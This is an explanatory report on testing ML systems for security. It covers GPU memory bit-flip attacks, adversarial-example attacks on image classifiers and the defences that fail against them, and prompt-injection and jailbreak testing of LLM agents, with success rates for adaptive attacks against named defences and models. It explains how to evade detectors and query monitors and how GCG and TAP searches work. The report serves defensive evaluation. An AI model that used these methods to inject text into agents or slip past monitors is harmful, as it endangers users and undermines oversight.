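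The evidence on data-centre GPUs is favourable but limited. Many of them use HBM, a type of memory built from stacked chips. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and GPUThor found none on an A30 with HBM2. The H100 uses HBM3 with ECC inside the memory chips, which Lin and colleagues expect to hide single flips. From the A100 onwards, server GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder for one customer to crash other customers' programs.

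But none of this proves that HBM is immune. GPUThor found 57,247 bit flips in four banks of an A6000, while the best published attack a year earlier had found eight in the same number of banks on that type of card. The attack patterns that failed on HBM were designed for GDDR6, and getting past HBM's protections may require different ones. Lin and colleagues also warn that the A100's ECC would miss triple flips, although nobody has produced any on that card.

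### What to ask about a particular machine

The hypothetical hospital should start by asking its cloud company how customers share the GPU. Under time-slicing, customers take turns on the whole card and their data can lie side by side in memory, which is the setting GPUHammer assumes. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels, so an attacker's rows are never next to the hospital's. Renting the whole card has the same effect. Neither arrangement helps if the hospital runs untrusted code on the card, because an attacker can try to take over the host even when alone on the machine, so the hospital should also ask whether the IOMMU is on.

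The next thing to check is the exact model of the card, because the type of memory isn't enough to show whether a card is vulnerable. The A10 uses GDDR6 and belongs to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards, but GPUThor produced no flips on it. Cards of the same model also differ. Among the 16 vulnerable A6000s that Hu and colleagues tested, the rate ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. A test that finds no flips on one card is therefore poor evidence about another. Nobody should run these tests on a shared machine, because they could crash other customers' work.

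ECC is often off by default on GDDR6 cards, and some cloud companies don't let customers turn it on. The hospital should ask to see the setting as read from the machine itself. GPUHammer found that ECC slowed machine-learning tasks on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. ECC also takes up about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB of the card's 48. A classifier that needs 100 milliseconds for an X-ray would need at most about 110. A hospital can easily accept that delay, though a company that serves a language model to millions of people may hesitate.

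With ECC on, the error records can reveal an attack in progress. The cloud company should watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, for uncorrectable errors and for unexpected resets. After each uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces the damaged row with a spare, and it runs out of spares after eight replacements in the same bank. During the GPUThor tests, the A6000 reached that limit within 18 hours and flagged itself as defective. Ageing memory can cause the same signs, so they don't prove an attack, but they are a reason to move the model to another card and check its weights against a trusted copy.

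Records that show few errors are weaker evidence, because the triple flip that led to a takeover appeared in the count as one ordinary corrected error. The counter also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising, so the company needs to save readings regularly rather than check the total once a year.

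## Testing a classifier with altered inputs

An attacker who cannot reach a model's weights may still be able to send it an input. To measure how well an image classifier resists altered inputs, testers take pictures that it labels correctly and search for small changes that make the label wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the model labels correctly both before any change and under every attack tried within the perturbation budget, which limits how much a picture may change. This figure is an upper bound, because a better search might cause more errors. Text needs other methods because words cannot be altered by small numerical amounts as pixels can.

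The choice of search depends on what the attacker can see. Testers should start with the worst case, an attacker with full access to the weights, since the model's owner already has that access.

### One step or many

A white-box attacker can compute the slope of the loss for every pixel. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about

slope₁ × δ₁ + slope₂ × δ₂ + …

If no pixel may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

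x′ = x + ε × sign(slopes).

This is the fast gradient sign step that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014. The move from (1, 1) to (0.6, 1.4) in the small classifier was one such step.

The rise in loss equals ε times the sum of the sizes of all the slopes, so tiny changes add up in a large picture. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. If every slope has size 0.05 and the budget ε is 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness levels), the loss rises by 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.05, or about 4.8. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out and typically move the loss by about 0.09.

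The formula assumes that the slopes stay constant over the whole step. Consider a model with one input a and the score 3|a − 0.5| − 0.5. At a = 0 the score is 1 and falls as a rises, so an attacker who wants a negative score and has a budget of 1 moves to a = 1. The score there is also 1, so the attack fails, although a smaller step to a = 0.5 would have given a score of −0.5.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

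next x = clip(x + η × sign(slopes at x)).

Here η is the step size, and "clip" moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its limit. With η = 0.25, the attack reaches 0.25 and then 0.5, where it succeeds. With η = 1, it alternates between 1 and 0 and never succeeds. Running for 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence that an attack was strong.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in practice. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps, however many were run. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. In the example, halving the step size once, from 1 to 0.5, is enough.

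### Choosing what to maximise

PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, which works badly on very confident models. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Scores of 9 and 6 give p = 0.953 and a factor of 0.047. Multiplying all the model's scores by ten, to 90 and 60 in this case, leaves its decisions unchanged but shrinks the factor to about 10⁻¹³. This is computed as zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the attack has no direction to move in.

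Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered that only to 79.67%, while other attacks with the same budget lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 uses the raw scores z instead:

minimise over x′: ‖x′ − x‖² + c × max(0, z_correct − z_best other).

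The second part reaches zero when another class's score equals that of the correct class. This form is used to find the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD works within a fixed budget. The tester has to try several values of c, because the label stays the same if c is too low and the change is larger than necessary if c is too high. The tester gets a distance for every picture and can use these distances to calculate the robust accuracy at any budget. For the point (1, 1) in the small classifier, the smallest change by the ℓ2 norm moves it to (0.6, 1.2), at a distance of 0.45.

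Extreme scaling can still distort a loss based on raw score differences. Croce and Hein therefore divide the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. The ratio is 3/7 for scores of 9, 6 and 2, and also for 90, 60 and 20.

### Why AutoAttack became the usual minimum

Researchers who propose a defence usually also test it, and they can accidentally choose weak attack settings. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into one test, AutoAttack. A picture counts as spoiled if any of the four succeeds. The last column of the table gives the largest overestimate of a model's robust accuracy from each attack alone, compared with the best of the four.

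| Attack | What it does | Effort per picture | Worst overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the loss within the budget | 100 steps | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, ratio of scores | Pushes towards each of nine wrong labels | 100 steps per label | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that works | 100 steps for each of nine labels | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Searches at random, without gradients | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

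Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with no randomness in their answers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, because an adaptive attack, which is designed for one particular defence, can still do better.

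The hypothetical hospital cannot use the standard version on its X-ray classifier because the ratio needs a third-highest score (and a fourth in the targeted version), and the classifier has only two classes. The hospital's testers could instead use the plain difference between the two scores and repeat the attack with the scores divided by 10, 100 and 1,000.

The number of pictures tested also affects how precise the result is. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of a robustness benchmark's documentation, includes a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. One model had 58% robust accuracy under plain PGD and 52% under two of the four parts of AutoAttack. Under the full AutoAttack on the whole test set, the same model had 59.53%. The stronger test gave the higher figure only because 50 pictures are a small sample, with a standard error of about seven points.

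### When the attacker sees scores

An attacker who receives a score or probability with each answer can measure slopes without being able to compute them. To find the slope for the first input of the small classifier at (1, 1), they send (1.1, 1) and (0.9, 1), which score 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing the difference in score, 0.4, by the distance between the inputs, 0.2, gives 2, the exact weight. This takes two queries per input number, or 301,056 for a single gradient on a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture. Attackers therefore shift all the pixels at once in a random direction, measure the slope along it, and average over many such directions. This gives a rough estimate with far fewer queries.

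Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating gradients. It picks a square at a random place in the image, changes the pixels inside it by the maximum allowed amount, and keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to the others. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Each attempt takes one query, and a defence that only hides gradients has no effect on the attack.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 59 black-box attacks in 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Square Attack was the best of the random searches that use scores. But the best attacks overall, MCG and PRGF, also used a surrogate, which is the attacker's own model, to find promising search directions. A tester who runs only Square Attack may therefore overestimate how many queries a well-prepared attacker needs.

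Zheng and colleagues found that newer designs such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 withstood query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Every kind of query attack needed more queries for pictures far from the decision boundary (where the label changes). An average can hide this difference, so testers should also report how many pictures were successfully attacked within the first hundred queries.

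### When the attacker sees only labels

Small changes usually leave the label the same, so an attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether a change helped. They can instead start with an input that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original.

In the small classifier, the attacker wants a negative point close to (1, 1) and starts from (0, 3), which is negative. They test the midpoint between the two, keep the half that contains the change of label, and repeat. After ten queries, they have located the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length, at (0.75, 1.5), which is 0.56 from (1, 1). The attacker then moves along the boundary by trying small sideways steps, shifting each new point a little closer to (1, 1), and keeping those that remain negative. This search ends near (0.6, 1.2), at the smallest possible distance of 0.45.

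In a picture with thousands of pixels, most random sideways steps make little progress. More efficient attacks test a batch of points around the current one and use those that keep the wrong label to estimate which way the boundary faces. CISA, which takes that estimate partly from a surrogate model, had the highest success rate and the fewest queries of the label-only methods in BlackboxBench. This held under both norms tested, for attacks seeking any wrong label and for those seeking a chosen one. Withholding probabilities therefore slows attacks but doesn't prevent them.

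### When the attacker sees nothing

An attacker who can't query the victim can run a white-box attack on a surrogate and submit the altered input to the victim once. Whether the attack transfers depends on how similar the two models are. Training the small classifier on the same points in a different order produced weights of (3, −1) instead of (2, −1). The altered point (0.6, 1.4) scores −0.2 on the original version but 0.4 on the retrained one, so the attack fails on the retrained version. With a budget of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the attacker can reach (0.4, 1.6), which scores −0.8 on the original and −0.4 on the retrained version, so both misclassify it.

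Larger changes are easier to notice, so researchers look for changes that depend less on the particular surrogate. Some resize or otherwise transform the picture before each step, and others attack several surrogates together. SIA, which applies many transformations to one picture, was the best single method that Zheng and colleagues tested when any wrong label counted as a success. Combined with a group of surrogates, it fooled the victim models 78.5% of the time on average, the highest rate among 98 pairs of methods.

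Altered inputs transfer better between models trained in the same way. Inputs made to fool a surrogate with ordinary training may fail against a model trained to resist attacks, and a tester who tries only that surrogate will overestimate the model's safety. To imitate an outside attacker, the hospital's testers could fine-tune the downloadable starting model on public X-rays, alter X-rays to fool the resulting model, and count how many of them also fool the hospital's version.

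### Defences that only hid the gradient

ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted nine papers in 2018 whose defences were supposed to withstand white-box attackers but came without a proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested all nine under the papers' own threat models. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients: the design left the attacker without usable slopes, while the adversarial examples were still there. The new attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the defences and to 55% for the seventh. (Some of the designers had also suggested adding adversarial training, which these figures leave out.)

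Obfuscated gradients come in three kinds, and the paper has a way around each.

A **shattered** gradient is missing or wrong. Suppose the small classifier rounds its inputs to the nearest half before scoring them. Tiny changes then have no effect, so every slope is zero and PGD stays at (1, 1). The attacker can keep the rounding when computing scores but ignore it when computing slopes, since rounded inputs are close to the originals. That gives the same slopes as before, 2 and −1, and the same altered point, (0.6, 1.4). The defence rounds this point to (0.5, 1.5), which scores −0.5. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

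A **stochastic** gradient changes from one run to the next because the defence includes a random step, such as resizing the picture or switching off parts of the network at random. Since a single gradient is then a poor guide, an attacker can average many to get a good one, as Croce and Hein do with 20.

A **vanishing or exploding** gradient occurs when a defence processes the picture in a loop before classifying it. The gradient is the product of the slopes of all the passes, so if each pass halves the gradient, 50 passes leave about 10⁻¹⁵ of the original. The attacker can restrict the search to pictures that the loop would leave unchanged, then compute the gradient without the loop.

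RobustBench, the benchmark whose documentation contains the 50-picture demonstration, has entry rules that match these three kinds. It accepts only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. Its maintainers explain that defences that break these rules, apart from those with a proof, often hinder gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. Such defences remain common outside the benchmark. A survey of defences by Wu and colleagues lists cleaning up the input and adding randomness to the answers among the main methods at inference.

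### Signs that the attack has failed

A high robust accuracy can mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poor. Athalye and colleagues give five signs of a poor attack:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One step does better than many | Many small steps can reach everything that one step can |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | The white-box attacker knows everything the other does, and more |
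| Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the picture with a completely different one |
| Random changes work where gradients fail | Gradients should find adversarial examples more easily than chance does |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every change allowed under the small budget is still allowed |

The third sign is the easiest to check. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.5 per pixel, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The model must then give every picture the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed 10%. If PGD at this budget leaves accuracy at 30%, the attack isn't working properly.

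The defence k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, illustrates the second sign. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein's three white-box attacks reduced accuracy to 79.28%, 39.99% and 32.34%, but Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Because Square Attack had lowered accuracy further than any of the white-box attacks, even this figure seemed too high. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, obtained with 30 restarts of Square Attack and one more run of Auto-PGD.

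A small gap between black-box and white-box results is less alarming. On eight of nine classifiers for handwritten digits, the black-box Square Attack beat every white-box attack by 0.6 to 5.6 points, but all eight kept at least 82% robust accuracy. In such cases the white-box attack needs more work, but the defence may be sound.

A standard test can also miss hidden gradients in recent models. One RobustBench entry added a component called MeanSparse to a robust CIFAR-10 model. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first, but Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, below the leader. Another entry, which added a block based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluation also included adversarial examples made on its base model. An assessor should therefore ask for the best known robust accuracy and not only the AutoAttack figure.

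*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives testers a checklist of common flaws but calls it "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. It notes that Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the 2018 defences than attacking them, so a supplier who wants a defence properly tested should provide working code.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

One of the two ICLR defences that didn't hide their gradients was adversarial training as Madry and colleagues practised it. It kept 47% accuracy under attack. As a formula, the method has two levels:

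minimise over w the average of [ maximise over δ the loss L(f_w(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε ].

For each batch of pictures, the trainer runs PGD on the current model to alter the pictures, then updates the weights using the altered pictures and their correct labels. With ten PGD steps, this takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The method doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum and a better attack may find changes that weren't used in training. But in 2020 Croce and Hein found that the most robust models were all trained with some form of it.

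These are figures from RobustBench and, for ImageNet, from Ecosyste.ms' copy of its documentation:

| Dataset and budget per pixel | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Current leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
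| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training, ResNet-50, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Current leader, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic pictures, but it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test pictures under attack. Progress on the leaderboard also seems to have stalled. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024.

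The ImageNet leader has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is also a much larger network. A fair comparison would use the same network after ordinary training. Bunzel looked up that figure for as many of the leaderboard's models as possible. Where the architecture matched exactly, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These averages include older models and rely on published accuracies from different training recipes, so a buyer should ask the supplier for an ordinary version of the same model to compare.

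Bunzel's robust accuracies come from AutoAttack alone. The ImageNet model with the highest of these, 62.12%, ranks third by best known robust accuracy, at 58.92%.

Robustness to small pixel changes doesn't necessarily extend to other changes. In the benchmark's documentation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model correctly labelled 74.4% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly labelled between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of disturbance. The hospital would have to test blur, noise and contrast changes separately.

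### Proofs that no small change works

Attacks can show that a model fails, but only a proof can rule out failure. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen and colleagues gave it in 2019, provides a proof for almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, with standard deviation σ for each pixel, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below

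R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and changing the input moves the cloud's centre. A share p of the copies have the winning label. In the worst case, all the others lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path, Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the original centre. The winning label keeps its majority until the centre reaches that boundary, so R is σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

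The tester can only estimate p. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. There is therefore a small risk that sampling error makes the guarantee wrong, and each answer takes 1,000 runs of the model. Noise also makes pictures harder to classify, so a larger σ gives a larger radius but more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

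A radius of 0.58 is small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour picture, it allows each number to change by about 0.4 of a brightness level, a tenth of the 4/255 budget used for ImageNet. The proof also covers only whether the label is stable, so a smoothed classifier that wrongly labels an urgent X-ray "routine" can still have a certificate for that label.

Other methods prove robustness from the network's weights, without noise. Such a proof gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper limit. For one digit classifier that Croce and Hein tested, the limits were 93.32% and 93.96%, so a better attack could lower the upper limit by at most 0.64 percentage points. A small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has limits of 32.24% and 32.64%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

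### Watching the queries

Attacks that rely on the classifier's answers send it many near-copies of one picture. A service can store a short fingerprint of each recent picture, made so that similar pictures get similar fingerprints, and raise an alarm when one account sends too many pictures with similar fingerprints. To test this monitor, the tester runs the score and label attacks with it switched on and records how many pictures they get misclassified before the first alarm. The tester then runs ordinary traffic through the monitor to count false alarms. For the hospital, this traffic should include follow-up X-rays of the same patient, which also look alike.

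Monitoring guarantees nothing about the model. An attacker can spread queries over several accounts or use a surrogate model to reduce the number needed, and an adversarial example transferred from a surrogate takes only one query. A monitor is most useful against an attacker with a single account and no good surrogate, and the threat model should state whether any likely attacker fits that description.

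### Printed pictures and real objects

When a camera supplies the input, the attacker may control only an object in front of it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) cites experiments in which printed pictures and solid objects fooled image classifiers, even without direct access to the model. The object's distance, angle and lighting vary, and any of these variations can make a change computed for one digital picture ineffective. Attackers address this by averaging gradients over many simulated views, and they use the same averaging approach against randomised defences.

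A physical test should cover the range of distances, angles and lighting in the threat model. The tester photographs an altered object and an unaltered one in each condition and compares the model's error rates on the two. A successful attack proves that the method is practical in those conditions, but a failed one proves little, because a model that classifies an altered sign correctly in all of 300 photographs could still have a true error rate of 1%. Photographs taken minutes apart in the same light also provide less information than 300 independent ones.

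The hospital can skip this test as long as its X-rays arrive as files, because anyone who can alter a file can set every pixel exactly. It would need the test if a clinic began sending phone photographs of X-ray films, because someone could then attack the classifier by marking the film.

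## Testing a language model with hostile text

Someone attacking an image classifier can brighten a pixel by one level, but an attacker can't change a language model's input by such a small step, because no word lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A free-text answer also has no single correct label, so testers need a written rule for what counts as wrong. The rule can be a policy on what the model must never produce, or a task it should have carried out faithfully.

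### Two kinds of attacker

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants output that the provider forbids. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party whose text reaches the model through a web page, document or message. *AutoPI* (2026) divides a model's input into the developer's instructions, the user's message and data such as retrieved pages. The model should follow the first two and ignore any instructions in the data.

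The three conditions of the common framework take a different form for each attacker:

| Condition | User who wants forbidden output | Third party whose text the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Stealthiness | Matters only if a filter or monitor is watching | The text has to pass any filters, and the agent's answer should not alert the user |
| Benign consistency | Other people's answers stay the same, since the model is unchanged | The agent should still finish the user's task, or the user may investigate |
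| Adversarial inconsistency | The answer contains what the policy forbids | The agent does what the attacker wants |

A user who attacks a model with no filter can write anything, however strange. If there is a detector, the attacker can add a penalty for setting it off, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does in its tests:

minimise over the text: −log p(target answer | text) + λ × detection penalty.

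The target answer is usually an opening phrase in which the model agrees to help. A model can agree and then write something useless, so a low loss doesn't prove that the attack worked.

The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on whether the agent must also conceal what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid this in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those cases also met the conditions on the final answer, so the reported success rate was 8.5%.

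### Searching over words

An attacker who has a language model's weights can still use gradients on text, because the model converts each token into a list of numbers and the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. An attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses these gradients to predict which token replacements would make the target answer more likely, then tries a batch of them on the model and keeps the best. GCG is closer to the search for critical bits than to the gradient attacks on images, because replacing a token is a large change, like flipping a sign bit, and the gradient gives only a rough estimate of its effect.

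Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested this against agents in AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. GCG succeeded in 23.0% of runs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In a comparison on two of the four domains, choosing replacements at random worked about as well as using gradients (roughly 33% and 25% success, respectively).

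TAP, a search that didn't need the weights, succeeded in 44.6% of runs. One language model writes several versions of the hostile text, a second scores the agent's responses, and the first revises the most promising versions. As with image classifiers, this result suggests that the white-box attack, GCG, is poor, so a language model that withstands it may still be easy to attack.

GCG surrounds the attacker's instruction with strings of unrelated words and symbols, which a filter can often recognise, whereas TAP produces readable prose. GCG's strings also transferred poorly between model families. Those optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

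### What a fixed list of attacks misses

The simplest test is to send a model a published list of hostile texts and count how many work. Developers may have trained or tuned the defence on the same list, and many of the texts may be ones that worked on older models. A real attacker can also read the model's response and try something else. In an adaptive test, the tester or a program does the same, revising the text after each failure, preferably with knowledge of how the defence works.

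Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed list of attacks to above 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections, it rose from 2% to 96%.

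The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced. If the agent repeats an action, the data must have caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about it, and 95% of the time with the details.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows the same gap in newer models. On 1,024 web tasks, the original injections succeeded 0.49% to 4.00% of the time against seven agents. With up to 64 attempts to revise them, the range was 30.66% to 95.41%. Some of this increase could come from trying more often, which a tester can check by sending the unrevised text 64 times. But revision does seem to matter. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model the same number of queries either as separate tries or as a sequence it could learn from, and the model broke more defences with the sequence.

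### Success on the first try and after many

The table gives recent results for agents. The Claude Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat's description of Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a safety report on the model. The Gemini result comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

| Agent and setting | First try or fixed text | After many tries | Source |
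|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Sonnet 5, web tasks | 2.05% | 30.66% within 64 | *BrowseSafe++* |
| GPT-5.5, web tasks | 0.49% | 65.23% within 64 | *BrowseSafe++* |
| Kimi K2, web tasks | 0.59% | 95.41% within 64 | *BrowseSafe++* |
| Gemini 4 Argon, calling tools | – | 13% within 150, 34% within 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |

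These tests used different tasks and attackers, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. The two rows for Opus 4.6 show how much one model's results depend on the setting. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the 78.6% figure fell to 57.1%.

First-try success rates don't reliably predict success rates after many tries. If every attempt on the screen-operating agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends looking at results for each task as well as the average. In its tests of agents, repeating the attacks raised average success from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases.

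The strength of the attacker matters as much as the number of tries. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 16 copies of a model search together for injections, sharing notes and their best results. Copies of Gemini 3.8 Flash never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, but copies of Argon broke it in 13 of 100 scenarios. A tester who used only Flash would have reported a perfect score. The researchers had switched off Google's separate filters, so the figures describe the model alone, not the finished product.

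Public competitions test models against many attackers at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a 2025 competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for attacks typed directly by the user. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later competition, held in the last quarter of 2025, with 464 participants and 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found a working attack against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

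The lower success rates in the later competition don't measure progress, because the scenarios, models and rules had changed. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

Newer models do better on several tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Attacks collected in the public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but those attacks are now a fixed list. Gemini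 4 Argon best shows the risk of relying on such scores, since an adaptive attacker still broke it in a third of scenarios.

### Choices the tester has to make

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the researchers' automated search broke 69% of them. By July 2026, GPT-Red, an OpenAI model trained to attack other models, found more working injections than people had on the same competition scenarios. People may still think of kinds of attack that a program never tries, so a thorough test uses both.

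An attacking model can also refuse to help. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of the final texts from unsuccessful searches were empty or contained a refusal. Rewording its instructions and penalising refusals cut this to about 23%. A tester who doesn't read the hostile texts could wrongly conclude that the target is robust when the attacker had refused to attack it.

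If the budget allows only a fixed list of attacks, it matters which model they were collected from. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models they tested, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

The threat model should determine how many attempts the attacker gets and what feedback they see. An outsider who emails the office assistant can practise on their own account, so a realistic test could allow 200 attempts on a copy, then a single email to an assistant with different mail and a different request. A worst-case test would also give the attacker the assistant's full responses. Both tests should cover every defence being compared. *RATION* (2026) tailored its adaptive attacks only to its own defence and warns that the rival defences may therefore look safer than they are.

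**Grading success.** A program can check whether the assistant forwarded a message and to whom, but a human or model must judge whether a summary is misleading. Hofer and colleagues used a model judge to guide their search. Against Qwen3-4B, it flagged every attack that worked, but only 52.3% of the attacks it flagged had worked, so grading with it would have nearly doubled the apparent success rate.

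The attacker's goal also affects the result. Kurakin and colleagues used harmless goals, such as recording a blood pressure reading during a tutoring task. A model might refuse a harmful action because it recognises the harm, even though it would follow other instructions from the same source. Harmless goals therefore test whether the model ignores instructions from that source altogether, though harmful ones are closer to the damage an owner fears.

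Testers should also measure how well the system does its ordinary tasks. *AgentAntibody* (2026) reports the share of user tasks completed with and without an attack, alongside attack success. Suppose the office assistant completes 90 of 100 tasks without an attack. A filter that deletes every suspicious email might cut attack success from 30% to 2% but also reduce completed tasks to 40. Testers who measured only attack success would miss that loss.

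The test should give the agent the same tools and permissions it will have when deployed. An assistant that can only write summaries cannot forward private mail, so its low leak rate cannot be used to estimate how often a version that can send messages would leak mail.

### Training a model to resist

Developers also use adversarial training on language models. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks fails for these models, as it does for image classifiers, and that developers have to keep searching for attacks during training.

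OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, against defending models. GPT-Red could edit one tool result or a few unprotected files and try its text on the defending model. It earned a reward if its final attack was valid and worked. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task, which discouraged them from refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

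The results are the strongest argument for this approach. GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in the competition scenarios, which GPT-5.6 had not seen in training. GPT-5.6 also withstood 95.9% of one hard class of direct injections, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Training also protects the model wherever it is used, so each customer does not have to set up a defence.

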